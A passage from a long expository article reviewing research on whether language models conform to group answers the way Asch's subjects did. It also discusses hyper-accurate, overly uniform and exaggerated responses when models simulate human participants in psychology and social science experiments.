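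When asked about the hikers, for example, GPT-6 Sol most often called the view "breathtaking". When ten participants chose "spectacular", which it also sometimes wrote, it followed them 98% of the time, but it never followed ten participants who chose "obstructed".

The information account predicts this pattern, because other people's answers can sway a choice between plausible words but can't make an absurd word plausible. The pattern is harder to explain with the simulation account. Asch's subjects almost never chose a wrong line when they were alone, but they did so on more than a third of critical trials with the group. A simulated subject should therefore agree at least occasionally that the hikers came for an obstructed view. But nobody has measured how often people would agree to such a word, and it may be harder to accept than a line that is an inch too long.

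Rajasekaran and Vasileiou call the shift toward a model's own words informational and the shift toward words it never produced closer to normative, though they don't claim that a model feels social pressure. The second label doesn't fit words that are close in meaning very well. A close synonym may be a good answer that the model happened not to give in 100 attempts, so other people's choice of it is still evidence. Words distant in meaning are the closest counterpart to Asch's wrong lines, and the models never yielded to those.

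The averages for near and medium words also include a few questions in which the group pushed a model back to its own favorite. GPT-6 Luna most often wrote "loneliness" in a sentence about a new pupil, but in the multiple-choice question it preferred "alienation", a near word it hadn't written before. The group therefore chose "loneliness", and the resulting 60-point shift counts toward the average for near words. This affects three of the 40 questions that pair a favorite with a near or medium word for the two GPT-6 models, so it probably changes their averages only slightly.

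### A smooth average made of jumps

With one other participant, the models shifted by an average of 22 points toward words they sometimes produced. By the fifth participant, the average shift was within three points of its final value of 49. These shifts are close to those of an evenly divided model that assigns each participant a 72% chance of being right, which would shift by 22 points after one answer, 49 after five and 50 after ten.

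Individual questions don't follow this curve. When GPT-6 Sol answered alone, it never chose "spectacular" over "breathtaking" in 100 attempts. It chose "spectacular" 9% of the time after one participant did so, and 99% after two. These percentages probably don't measure its beliefs, because it would then have to expect each participant to be right more than 98% of the time. More likely, the model considers both words good and nearly always gives the one it finds slightly better, and two participants' answers are enough to change which one that is. If the model switches suddenly on each question, but at different group sizes, the average can still be a smooth curve. The curve's match with Bayes' rule is therefore weak evidence of how a model weighs each answer.

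Sometimes a larger group had less influence. In a sentence about rainforest destruction, GPT-6 Sol shifted from "wanton" toward "indiscriminate" by 64 points with two participants, 49 with five and 29 with ten. Another model chose "deserted" for a gallery with few visitors 43% of the time when answering alone, but 2% after ten participants had chosen it. More independent evidence for a word shouldn't make a model less likely to choose it. The models may have treated ten identical answers as suspicious, but the experiment doesn't test this.

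### From words back to lines

These results may explain why Bose's blind line-judgment test found no conformity. The wrong line may have been so improbable an answer for those models that no reasonable number of votes could make it competitive, as with "obstructed" for GPT-6 Sol. This is an inference, because the two studies used different models and tasks, and neither varied the difficulty of the lines.

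Soffer and colleagues provide some support for it. Their written line task, which draws the lines as rows of equal signs, was hard for small models. When answering alone, models with up to 4 billion parameters averaged 48% correct, compared with 33% for guessing. Models with at least 27 billion parameters got 96%. Five of the 12 models conformed on more than 32% of the line questions, and all five had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Across all nine sets of questions, each model also tended to conform most on the sets that the other models found hardest.

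Soffer and colleagues count only questions that a model first answers correctly alone, but a correct answer can be a lucky guess. A model with 48% accuracy on three-option questions must get many of its correct answers by luck. When it switches to the group's answer, it may be abandoning a guess, whereas Asch's subjects who conformed gave up an answer they could see was right.

Uncertainty alone is probably not enough to make a model conform. The two Llama models Bose tested hardly ever followed the group on the blind symbol tasks, although they sometimes got these tasks wrong when answering alone.

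The wording of the prompts might explain part of the difference. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou list the answers of numbered "participants", and Soffer and colleagues tell the model it is taking part in a study. Neither prompt names Asch, but a column of identical answers from participants may be enough to suggest a conformity experiment. Bose's blind prompts avoided such language. If the models had taken the word "participants" as a general request to conform, they should have accepted the far words as well. The word could still have made them more willing to follow the group when choosing between plausible words. Attributing the same answers to five customers or five reference books would test this.

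### Advisers with a stated reliability

In most of these experiments, we don't know how reliable the model thinks the other people are. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, addressed this by stating the advisers' reliability in the prompt. They gave nine models decisions with two equally likely answers, such as whether a patient had appendicitis or diverticulitis. Each model received one piece of evidence of its own, such as a symptom, and the decisions of one to three advisers, some human and some AI. In each task, the evidence and every adviser were equally reliable.

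If a piece of evidence is right with probability *q*, an ideal reasoner adds ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) to the log-odds of the answer that the evidence supports. Zhong and colleagues estimated the weight that models gave the evidence, which is the amount they added divided by this ideal amount. A weight below 1 means that the model underweighted the evidence.

| Task | Reliability | Model's own evidence | Human advisers | AI advisers |
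|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 1.56 |

In all three tasks, as the evidence for the more likely answer grew, the models chose it more often and with more confidence. The information account predicts this. In the legal task, however, the models gave advisers almost twice as much weight as their own equally reliable evidence. Zhong and colleagues interpret this as a shift toward something like normative influence when uncertainty is high.

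The shift is smaller than expected from the weights because each piece of legal evidence is weak. Where the evidence justified 65% confidence, the models reported 68% on average. When one adviser contradicted the model's own evidence, the two should have canceled out, but the models sided with their own evidence in only 40% of cases.

The main problem with the interpretation is that each level of reliability was tested in a different task. The models may have deferred to legal experts because the subject was law, not because the evidence was weak. The other two tasks support this suspicion, since their reliabilities are close (70% and 66.7%), yet the models gave their own evidence more weight than they gave the advisers in one task and less in the other.

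A model could also give advisers too much weight because it misjudges how reliable they are, rather than to gain their approval. It might treat experienced lawyers as right more than 55% of the time, whatever the prompt states. Testing for normative influence would require varying whether the advisers learn what the model decided, which the experiment didn't do.

### When the group has a track record

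If a model treats other agents' answers as evidence, it should consider how often those agents were right before. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested this with BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice questions that mostly require reasoning. Six scripted agents answer before the model does. In the simplest misleading version, all six give the same wrong answer to a single question. In the "Trust" version, they answer several earlier questions correctly before giving a wrong answer to the last. In the "Doubt" version, they are wrong on the earlier questions and right on the last. Nobody tells the model which earlier answers were correct.

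Weng and colleagues define the conformity rate as the share of questions that a model answers correctly alone but incorrectly with the group. The rate averaged 23.5% in the simple version and 31.3% in the Trust version across the largest model from each of five families. A good record therefore made the group more persuasive on average, although the rate for Gemma 2 fell from 39.7% to 28.4%.

The Doubt version had the highest average, 47.2%, but "conformity" is a misleading name for what it measures. The group gives the right answer, and a model counts as conforming if it abandons that answer, which means moving away from the group. The information account can explain this if the model treats the group's choice of an option as a reason to avoid it, which can be reasonable when the group has been wrong several times in a row.

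A comparison between two Qwen models also suggests that some models weigh the group's answer against their own reasoning. Qwen2-72B corrected 56.1% of its earlier mistakes when the group was right, but gave up only 28.9% of its correct answers when the group was wrong. The much smaller Qwen2-7B changed its answer in 98.7% and 95.3% of these cases, respectively, so it followed the group almost regardless of whether the group was right.

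The conformity rates are hard to interpret because Weng and colleagues don't subtract the errors that a model would make on a second attempt without a group. If a model gets a question right in 70% of runs, it will get it wrong in 30% of repetitions even without a group. The rates also count every wrong answer as conformity, even one that nobody in the group gave. Differences between the versions are more informative than the absolute rates, but the Trust and Doubt prompts are much longer than the others, and length alone can cause mistakes.

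Weng and colleagues questioned two of the models about a sample of their conforming answers, but the replies did not settle why they conformed. Llama3-70B acknowledged that the others had influenced it in 160 of 254 cases, compared with 7 of 260 for Qwen2-72B. Llama3-70B was also willing to change its answer in 151 cases, so it may have been yielding to the questioner as well.

### A vote that others can see

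A secret ballot can separate informational from normative influence because it protects voters from disapproval without changing what they have learned from others. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) applied this to a question with no right answer. A model takes part in a meeting of 20 that must decide whether to display a banana or an apple. The prompt tells the model which fruit it prefers, then reports that several colleagues prefer the other. One sentence states whether the ballot is secret or the whole group will see each member's vote.

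Four of the six models followed their colleagues more often when the vote was public. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to this, but it conformed more when it was also told that the vote would count in its performance review, or that it would keep working with the same colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B didn't respond to any of these changes. The other five models also conformed more when their colleagues had seen the room and recorded the wall color and lighting, but Llama didn't.

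Simulation can explain the effect of a public vote, but the information account can't, because the colleagues' opinions are the same in both conditions. The prompt describes a team member with colleagues and perhaps a performance review to worry about, and such a person might prefer not to disagree with them about fruit. But an assistant that post-training has made agreeable could produce the same result without representing an employee. Bond and Smith also found no significant difference between public and hidden answers in Asch's task, so the human evidence for this effect is weaker than one might expect.

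The most serious alternative explanation is that the models treated the added sentence as an instruction. The prompt is short, and nothing else in it depends on who can see the vote, so a model trained to work out what a user wants may infer that the sentence is there to influence its choice. The model also has little reason to keep a preference it acquired a few lines earlier. Adding a sentence about an irrelevant feature of the ballot, such as the color of the paper, would show whether any added sentence changes the vote.

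The temperature setting can also make a small effect look large. Bito and colleagues ran the two Llama models at 0.1 and three of the others at zero. Suppose that publicity raises the probability of following the group from 48% to 52% at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, the same change raises it from 31% to 69%, and at zero, from 0% to 100%. Each condition had 120 runs, but repeating almost the same calculation doesn't add much evidence. The reported experiments also used only the vote about fruit, with the roles of the banana and the apple reversed in half of the runs.

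Bito and colleagues also recorded the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B just before it answered, and calculated how that activity changed when the prompt included the public ballot. They did the same for whether the colleagues in the prompt had seen the room. A model processes text in a series of layers, and up to about layer 25 the two changes in activity pointed in different directions. They became much more alike in the last five layers, where the model prepares its output. This may mean that the model handles approval and information separately. But the two changes to the prompt also use different words in different places, which could produce different activity in the early layers. Comparing two wordings of the sentence about the public ballot would show how much of the difference is due to wording.

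### Blue, green, human and machine

Group labels offer another test, because a color label such as Group Blue carries no information about the right answer. Soffer and colleagues compared three pairs of groups: Group Blue and Group Green, AI assistants and humans, and the model's own family (such as Llama) and GPT models. The table compares the results with an experiment on people that Dominic Abrams and colleagues published in 1990.

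| Who gives the wrong answer | People | Blue or green | AI or human | Model family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group mentioned | 32% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Own group | 58% | 16.4% | 17.4% | 16.4% |
| Other group | 8% | 4.2% | 11.8% | 6.9% |

The models' conformity changed in the same directions as people's. The match was closest when the majority came from the other color group, which cut conformity by about two-thirds in models and three-quarters in people. A majority from their own group raised conformity by only about a quarter in models, compared with four-fifths in people.

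The information account might explain why the models followed AI assistants more readily than humans. When the prompt didn't state how reliable the advisers were, the models may have treated the AI label as a sign of accuracy on multiple-choice questions. This would also fit the legal, medical and investment tasks, where the models gave human and AI advisers the same weight. Those prompts stated each adviser's reliability, so the label added no information about it.

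The labels blue and green can't be such a clue, and the simulation account explains this case better. A model that has learned from human text how people treat insiders and outsiders could reproduce the bias even when the label carries no information. However, psychologists have often sorted people into meaningless groups to study this bias, and the prompt mentions a study and an assigned group. The models may have recognized the design, or taken the mention of the label as a hint that it should matter. Bito and colleagues used a less obvious label, the color of a shirt. In their prompt, colleagues had repeatedly supported a speaker in a green shirt, and then a different person in green gave an opinion about the fruit. Three of the six models followed this person more often than someone in yellow, one followed them less often, and two never followed either.

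When Soffer and colleagues let the models reason before answering, conformity without labels fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. The average effects of a majority's identity across the three kinds of group were no longer significant, although a small effect of color remained. The information account predicts the general decline, because reasoning helped the models solve more questions alone, so they needed other people's answers less.

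### Group size and allies

Asch's subjects hardly reacted to a single opponent but often yielded to three, even though the opponents' answer was clearly wrong. In the word experiment by Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, one participant produced almost half of the largest average shift toward a model's own words. We would expect this if the first answer helps an undecided model choose. When the group's answer was as clearly wrong as the ones Asch's subjects heard, even ten participants had no effect. Neither result matches the sharp increase Asch found between one opponent and three.

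In both people and models, conformity levels off as the group grows. This similarity is only weak evidence that models simulate human subjects, because Bayes' rule also predicts it for anyone who is undecided.

Adding an ally who gives the right answer makes it easier to tell the explanations apart. In Asch's experiments, one ally removed most of the subjects' errors. An ally should matter much less to a model that only counts votes, because changing the vote from 7–0 to 6–1 only reduces the majority's lead from seven to five. If the model starts out evenly divided between two answers and treats each person as 60% likely to be right, the probability it assigns to the majority's answer falls only from 94% to 88%.

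Soffer and colleagues found that one ally without a group label barely changed average conformity, which was 14.1% with the ally and 13.3% without. The four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less with the ally, by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters followed the group in 10.4% of cases with no ally, 11.5% with two, 6.0% with three and 2.9% with four, which gave the right answer a majority. This looks more like counting votes than like a person gaining the courage to disagree because someone else has.

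An ally sometimes increases conformity, which vote counting can't explain. Qwen2.5-7B conformed 9.6 points more often with one ally than with none. In the Trust version of BenchForm, Qwen2-72B's conformity rate rose from about 30% to 39.9% when one of the six agents broke with the majority. When Soffer and colleagues had a model's own group give the wrong answer, adding one outsider who gave the right answer raised average conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%. The models may have avoided the right answer because it came from an outsider. In the two Qwen results, the dissenter had no group label. A single dissenter may have made the other answers look like a real vote instead of a trick, but nobody has tested this.

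## Answers too accurate and too uniform to be human

A model that simulates a person also has to simulate the gaps in that person's knowledge. A simulated subject who is right more often than a real one, or more certain of being right, has less reason to follow a mistaken group.

Aher and colleagues found such a mismatch and named it the hyper-accuracy distortion. It is the tendency of simulated participants to give correct answers that real participants would not know. Low variety is a separate problem, in which simulated participants give nearly the same answer as each other, right or wrong. For numerical estimates, the difference is visible in a standard formula. If the estimates *x* have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and the true value is *t*, then

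average of (*x* − *t*)² = (*m* − *t*)² + *s*²

The left side measures how wrong individuals are. A group can be far from the truth even with no spread (*s* = 0), or right on average despite a wide spread. In 1907, Francis Galton reported an example of the latter, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their median guess was 9 pounds off, less than 1%, although the interquartile range (from the 25th to the 75th percentile) was 74 pounds.

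### Fifteen hundred people who know the melting point of aluminum

Aher and colleagues tried to reproduce this "wisdom of crowds" with general-knowledge questions. They combined 500 surnames with the titles Mr., Ms. and Mx. to create 1,500 simulated people, and asked them ten questions. They wrote five of the questions and took the other five from an earlier study with 52 human participants. According to the prompt, the person could not look anything up and should guess if unsure. The model then filled in a whole number.

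People asked for the melting point of aluminum in degrees Celsius gave a median answer of 240, with an interquartile range of 532. People simulated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave a median of 660, which is correct, with an interquartile range of zero, so at least half of them answered exactly 660. The same happened on all ten questions, including how many chromosomes a dog has (78) and the speed of light to nine digits. ChatGPT was just as accurate, and GPT-4 differed mainly in rounding the speed of light.

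The table shows the five questions with human data, for four versions of the largest GPT-3 model. Each cell gives the median, with the interquartile range in parentheses.

| Question | People | davinci | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) | 206 (180) | 206 (0) | 206 |
| Melting point of aluminum, °C | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) | 660 (0) | 660 (0) | 660 |
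| 100 °C in °F | 200 (195) | 100 (132) | 38 (4) | 212 (0) | 212 (0) | 212 |
| Earth days in a Martian year | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 365 (254) | 366 (322) | 687 (0) | 687 |
| Speed of sound, m/s | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 343 (2) | 340 (2) | 343 (0) | 343 |

Accuracy and uniformity need separate names because answers can be uniform but wrong. In the temperature conversion, text-davinci-001 gave wrong answers close to 38 almost every time. A smaller model in the series put the number of bones in an adult at 6, with an interquartile range of 1.

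The first version, davinci, had only been pre-trained, and its answers varied widely, more than people's on three of the five questions and less on the other two. Aher and colleagues suspected that post-training had caused the change, since developers reward assistants for being truthful. The later versions presumably had more post-training, and they were more accurate. But OpenAI had not released the details of these models, and their pre-training data may also have differed. If text-davinci-003 had been pre-trained on more text about Mars, it could have learned the length of the Martian year without post-training. The trend isn't steady either. The spread for bones fell to zero in text-davinci-001, rose to 180 in the next version and then fell to zero again.

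Davinci's scatter also doesn't show that it was simulating ignorant people. A model that can't produce the correct answer, or fails to follow the question, also gives scattered numbers. Davinci's interquartile range for bones was three times the human one. To isolate the effect of post-training, researchers need to compare a model with a post-trained copy of itself and check the answers against real people's.

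### "Correct answers" to questions of opinion

The uniformity extends to questions with no correct answer. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) tested text-davinci-003 on 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a project that repeated 28 psychology experiments with large human samples. They ran each study about 1,000 times at a temperature of 1, expecting random token sampling to vary the answers.

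In six of the 14 studies, the model's answers to a central question hardly varied between runs, so the planned analysis was impossible. These questions included whether to sacrifice one life to save five and whether to choose a kiss from a favorite film star or $50. Park and colleagues call this the "correct answer" effect because the model answered such questions as if they had a single solution. The model reproduced the original finding in three of the eight studies they could analyze, while the human replications had reproduced it in four. Low variation also makes standardized effects larger, because researchers divide by the spread of the answers.

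On the political question, the model identified as conservative in 99.6% of runs, but as liberal in 99.3% when Park and colleagues reversed the order of the options. Both the "conservatives" and the "liberals" then gave right-leaning answers to a questionnaire about moral values. A simulated liberal should have some liberal values, so these runs don't look like samples of consistent people. The model may have been choosing an option by its position in the list. But order doesn't explain everything. Most of the other "correct answers" persisted when the order changed, and the one that Park and colleagues tested with different demographic details persisted then too.

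The uniformity counts against treating the runs as 1,000 different people, but the model could still be simulating somebody. The sample prompt that Park and colleagues print describes no particular respondent, and one person who answered the same question 1,000 times would also be consistent. Under the mixture formula, though, a prompt that doesn't specify the respondent should let the model simulate different characters in different runs. In these six studies, either one character dominated or all the characters gave the same answer.

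### When one model stands in for a population

Some experiments go wrong when the sample lacks variety, even if each answer is reasonable. The false-consensus effect is the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's own preference. In an experiment Bose ran for PsyAgentBench but excluded from the main results, the model states a preference and estimates the percentage of others who share it. Bose compares that estimate with the actual share across repeated runs of the same model.

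Suppose 90 of 100 runs prefer option A, and those 90 each estimate that 75% of others agree. That might be a good estimate for a human population, but among these runs it is 15 points too low, so the model appears to underestimate agreement. Bose found this reversal in every condition, by 3.8 to 18.5 points, and regards it as an artifact of the method. Comparing the estimates with the preferences of a separate population, such as real people, would solve the problem.

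Park and colleagues included two false-consensus scenarios, and their results fit this diagnosis. Psychologists usually test for the effect by checking whether people who choose an option expect it to be more popular than people who reject it do. In a scenario about a traffic ticket, text-davinci-003 showed an effect in the human direction, somewhat larger than in the human replication. In a scenario about appearing in a supermarket's television commercial, its answers were too uniform to analyze, because the test compares people who made different choices.

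Any conformity study that treats repeated runs of a model as a sample of people could make a similar error, because a hundred runs can match the average conformity of Asch's subjects without matching how much those subjects differed from one another.

### The distortion in newer models

Text-davinci-003 is several generations old, but both problems appear in later models. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compares people with "digital twins", simulated participants based on a real person's answers to more than 500 questions. The people and their twins took part in 19 new studies that measured 164 outcomes. In the main results, which come from GPT-4.1, the twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the outcomes, despite the personal detail in the prompt.

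In studies with objectively correct answers, the twins tended to show perfect knowledge where their human counterparts didn't. They also failed to show the attraction and compromise effects, in which an additional option changes how people choose between the original ones. Peng and colleagues call these results "hyper-rationality", a broader term than hyper-accuracy. The twins did show a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a classic version of the experiment, but not in a new one. Recall explains this difference better than simulation does, since people don't need to have read about a default to be influenced by it. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and overall performance remained modest at best.

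Directly telling a model to simulate an ignorant person may change only what that person claims to know. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* with five recent models from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families. They paired the names of obscure real things with similar invented names. For example, they paired psyllium husk, a food supplement, with "Psyllyer humb". The prompt described a person who knew little about the subject and stated that this person had never heard of the item.

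When Lee and colleagues asked two of the models, 96 times each, whether the simulated person knew the real item, the answer was never yes. But in a separate experiment, the simulated people rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher than their invented twins on a seven-point scale. All five models showed this difference, which ranged from 0.19 to 0.41. The simulated people rated real household chemicals with known hazards 0.57 points lower than the invented twins. In both cases, the ratings shifted in line with facts that the simulated people were not supposed to know.

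Lee and colleagues call this knowledge leakage. They had no human comparison group, which matters because someone who has never heard of psyllium husk may still find it more credible than "Psyllyer humb". Brands with a bad record also got ratings 0.63 points higher than their invented counterparts. That looks more like a general preference for names that sound real than like knowledge of what the brands had done. The experiment shows that the instruction doesn't make real and invented items equivalent, but it doesn't show how much of the difference would be absent from human ratings.

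Leakage can also involve skills. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) examines simulated students whose profiles list what they have mastered, which misconceptions they hold and where their reasoning should stop. It calls knowledge or reasoning that doesn't fit the profile "competence leakage". Aher and colleagues give an early example, a story by GPT-4 about a five-year-old who wonders how long a trip to the moon would take. It is plausible that she overheard the distance from her father, but she then divides 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour and gets 3,982 hours.

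### Post-training and human data

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, compared open-weight models before and after post-training, which the GPT-3 versions didn't allow. They collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants, then measured how much probability each model gave to the participants' actual responses. In almost every pair, the pre-trained model predicted people better than its post-trained version. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, although the pre-trained models were improving.

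This supports the suspicion about post-training, but it doesn't test hyper-accuracy directly, because a model can predict people badly by being too accurate, too uniform or wrong in some other way. Binz and colleagues examined whether post-training only concentrates probability on the most likely answer, as a lower temperature would. If so, the most likely answer would stay the same and would match people's responses as often as before. It matched them less often after post-training, so low variety can't be the whole cause. Raising the temperature would add random errors without restoring the errors people typically make, such as giving Mars a year of 365 days.

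*SimBench* (2025) found that pre-trained models came closer to human answers on survey questions that divided people, while instruction-tuned models did better where most people agreed. This would be expected if post-training reduces variety, because a narrow range of answers does little harm when people agree.

Training on human responses can restore some of the lost behavior. Centaur, a Llama model trained on data from psychology experiments, predicted people better on new tasks than it did before that training, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. But digital twins that Peng and colleagues built from Centaur performed worse than twins built from GPT-4.1, which they suggest may be due to the older Llama model underneath or the unfamiliar format. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports that training on people's own answers moved the variation between a model's responses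 toward the human level in all four of its evaluations. Instructions to answer naturally, or as an ordinary user of Reddit or StackExchange, had smaller or less consistent effects.

Another approach is to combine two models. Kang and colleagues had a pre-trained model write several candidate replies and an instruction-tuned model choose one, without editing it. Such pairs gave the best overall combination of accuracy and diversity in their experiments on conversations. Accuracy here means similarity to what people wrote, so a reply that showed too much knowledge would be less accurate. The method may still not stop a simulated participant from giving the melting point of aluminum, since the pre-trained model may know it too.

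Researchers can also supply the beliefs that a model fails to guess. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), none of the tested models could reproduce participants' starting opinions. Some models changed their opinions in a way that didn't differ significantly from people, but only when the researchers gave them realistic opinions to start with. This corrects one input to the simulation, but it requires data about the people the model is supposed to replace.

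### A participant who inherits the model's knowledge

The evidence on accuracy counts against the claim that models faithfully simulate ordinary people. It doesn't rule out simulation, because a model might simulate a person who somehow has the model's knowledge. Ms. Huang could hesitate, worry about looking foolish and then answer 660. In the mixture formula, the model would have picked a suitable character but assigned the wrong probabilities to that character's answers to factual questions.

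This weaker version of the simulation account still predicts that inherited knowledge will distort answers to questions the model can answer, while opinions and ignorance about invented things will vary roughly as much as they do in people. The "correct answers" to moral and political questions don't fit, because there was no knowledge to inherit. The experiment with invented names doesn't fit well either, because a model representing one person who had never heard of psyllium husk should have shown that ignorance in its ratings as well as its denials. The model may instead have followed the instruction when asked about it directly and used its own knowledge elsewhere.

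In an Asch trial, leaked knowledge should lower conformity by making the simulated subject more certain of the answer. Asch's students almost always picked the right line when they were alone, but in a group they could doubt their eyesight or blame the angle of their chairs. A model that reads "8 centimeters" has no such reason to doubt the length.

Suppose seven people give the same wrong answer, and the subject treats each as an independent witness who is right 60% of the time. Their answers multiply the odds that the wrong answer is correct by 1.5⁷, or about 17. If the subject was 90% sure of what he saw, the probability he assigns to the wrong answer rises from 10% to about 65%. If he inherits a model's near-certainty and starts out 99.9% sure, that probability rises only from 0.1% to about 1.7%.

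Leakage could thus help explain why Bose's models didn't conform when the prompt left the experiment unnamed. But it would have to be extensive. Let *q* be the share of runs in which leaked knowledge prevents yielding, and assume that the model otherwise yields as often as Asch's subjects did. The conformity rate is then

(1 − *q*) × 0.368

*q* must be at least 0.92 to bring this below 3%, the upper limit for zero conforming answers in 120. Simulated human yielding would then remain in at most one run in twelve, so the simulation account would explain little of the behavior. Leakage also can't account for gpt-oss-120B's 83.3% conformity in the named condition, because it only lowers the rate.

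Certainty matters less if the subject yields to avoid disapproval. Some of Asch's subjects saw the right answer and gave the wrong one anyway, and a simulation of them could know the exact length of every line and still conform. So if a model simulates both these subjects and those who doubt their eyes, leaked knowledge should stop only the doubters from conforming. If the model never conforms, that suggests it isn't simulating subjects who yield to avoid disapproval either.

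A model may also have learned Asch's published result, which pushes it toward the group's answer instead. If it gives the right line in some runs because it has high confidence in that answer, and the group's line in others because it has learned that subjects conform, its average conformity rate could be near 37% without it resembling any human subject.

Aher's questions could help separate these influences. Researchers could tell a simulated participant that five others put the melting point of aluminum at 300 degrees, then repeat the question for an invented metal. Many people could probably be swayed on both. A model whose knowledge leaks into the participant should follow the group only on the invented metal, but so should an assistant that answers as itself and treats the group's answers as evidence. Describing the participant as someone who knows nothing about metals would help tell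 the two apart. A faithful simulation should then follow the group on aluminum about as often as such people do.

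## Effects larger than those found in people

Asch measured how much worse students judged lines when a group contradicted them by comparing them with students who judged alone. Most psychology experiments measure a difference of this kind between conditions. A simulation may reproduce that difference accurately despite having participants who know too much, and it may exaggerate the difference even when their answers look ordinary. In large comparisons with published experiments, models have usually shown effects in the same direction as people, but often larger ones, which a faithful simulation of those people shouldn't produce.

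### Cohen's *d*

To compare effects across experiments with different scales, researchers often use Cohen's *d*. It is the difference between the mean answers of two groups, divided by the standard deviation of the answers within the groups:

*d* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

Suppose people rate a brand of coffee from 1 to 7. Those who have just seen an advertisement give it 4.5 on average, the others give it 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1.0, so *d* is 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.5. Simulated participants give the same averages, but their answers vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so their *d* is 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25. The advertisement seems to work two and a half times as well on the model, although it raised the average rating by half a point in both cases.

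If Δ is the shift in the average answer, the model's effect compares with the human one as follows:

*d*(model) / *d*(human) = [Δ(model) / Δ(human)] × [*s*(human) / *s*(model)]

A ratio above 1 can therefore come from a larger shift, from less variety, or from both.

Low variety also makes it easier for effects to reach statistical significance. With 100 participants in each group, the usual test statistic is *d* × √(100 / 2), which has to exceed about 2 for significance. A *d* of 0.2 gives 1.4, which isn't significant. If the standard deviation drops from 1.0 to 0.4, the same difference in means gives a *d* of 0.5 and a statistic of 3.5, which is. So a model can show a significant effect where people showed none, even if it reacted no more strongly than they did.

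In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), people and simulations of those same people took part in five social science experiments. When the model knew only a person's demographic details, it overestimated Cohen's *d* by a median factor of 8.2. When it also had an interview with the person and their survey answers, the factor was still 4.9. If the simulations had shifted by as much as the people, their standard deviation would have to be about an eighth of the human one in the first case and a fifth in the second. The published factors aren't enough to tell how much of the overestimate came from low variety and how much from larger shifts. In one experiment, simulations of the same people showed significant effects in opposite directions, 0.23 with demographic details and −0.16 with survey answers.

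Researchers can remove the influence of low variety by dividing both shifts by the human standard deviation. Conformity rates are percentages, which aren't divided by a standard deviation, so the problem doesn't arise in the same form. But a low temperature can still exaggerate a difference between two rates, as in the vote about bananas and apples.

### Published findings, repeated with models

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 experiments from leading social science journals with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3, all now well behind current models. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, report that the models reproduced 73% to 81% of the published main effects and 46% to 63% of the interactions. A main effect is the overall change that one factor causes. An interaction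 occurs when one factor changes the effect of another, for example if group pressure works better on strangers than on friends.

Many effects were larger in the models than in the original studies, and some were significant in the models where the original participants had shown no significant effect. Too little variation in the models' answers would produce this pattern, but so would larger shifts in those answers.

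Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication*, found a similar success rate in marketing research. They took 133 findings about media messages from 45 studies published in the *Journal of Marketing* between January 2023 and May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet played 19,447 participants, who saw the original texts, pictures and videos. They report that the model reproduced 76% of the 111 main effects and 68% of all the findings. By subtraction, it reproduced only six or seven of the 22 interactions. Yeykelis's company, Viewpoints AI, works on such simulations.

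The gap between main effects and interactions appears in both projects. A model could reproduce many main effects using information about which kinds of message generally work, but reproducing an interaction requires information about whom they work on or under what conditions. Part of the gap may also come from the human studies. Interactions are harder to detect, so some of the published ones may have been chance results that new human participants wouldn't show either.

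That possibility applies to the main effects too. Aarhus University's *Replicability under the microscope* describes an international project that retested findings from 164 published studies in economics, psychology and other social sciences, using new or independent data. About half held up, often with weaker effects. If the experiments repeated with models are typical of such research, a model that reproduces three-quarters of the published effects reproduces more of them than people would. Those experiments may not be typical, because studies based on short written scenarios could hold up better than others. Still, a success rate above 70% doesn't necessarily mean that a model simulates people well.

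### Seventy survey experiments and a factor of two

Success rates based on direction and significance give little information about the size of effects. *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compares the sizes directly. It covers 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The researchers who ran these experiments had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the striking results. Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 profiles of invented respondents and the text of each experiment, then compared the simulated answers under the different versions of the text.

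GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, and the correlation stayed high for experiments not yet published or posted when its training data ended. This is good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't recalling individual results. But it systematically overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to a commentary by the economist Steve Bickley.

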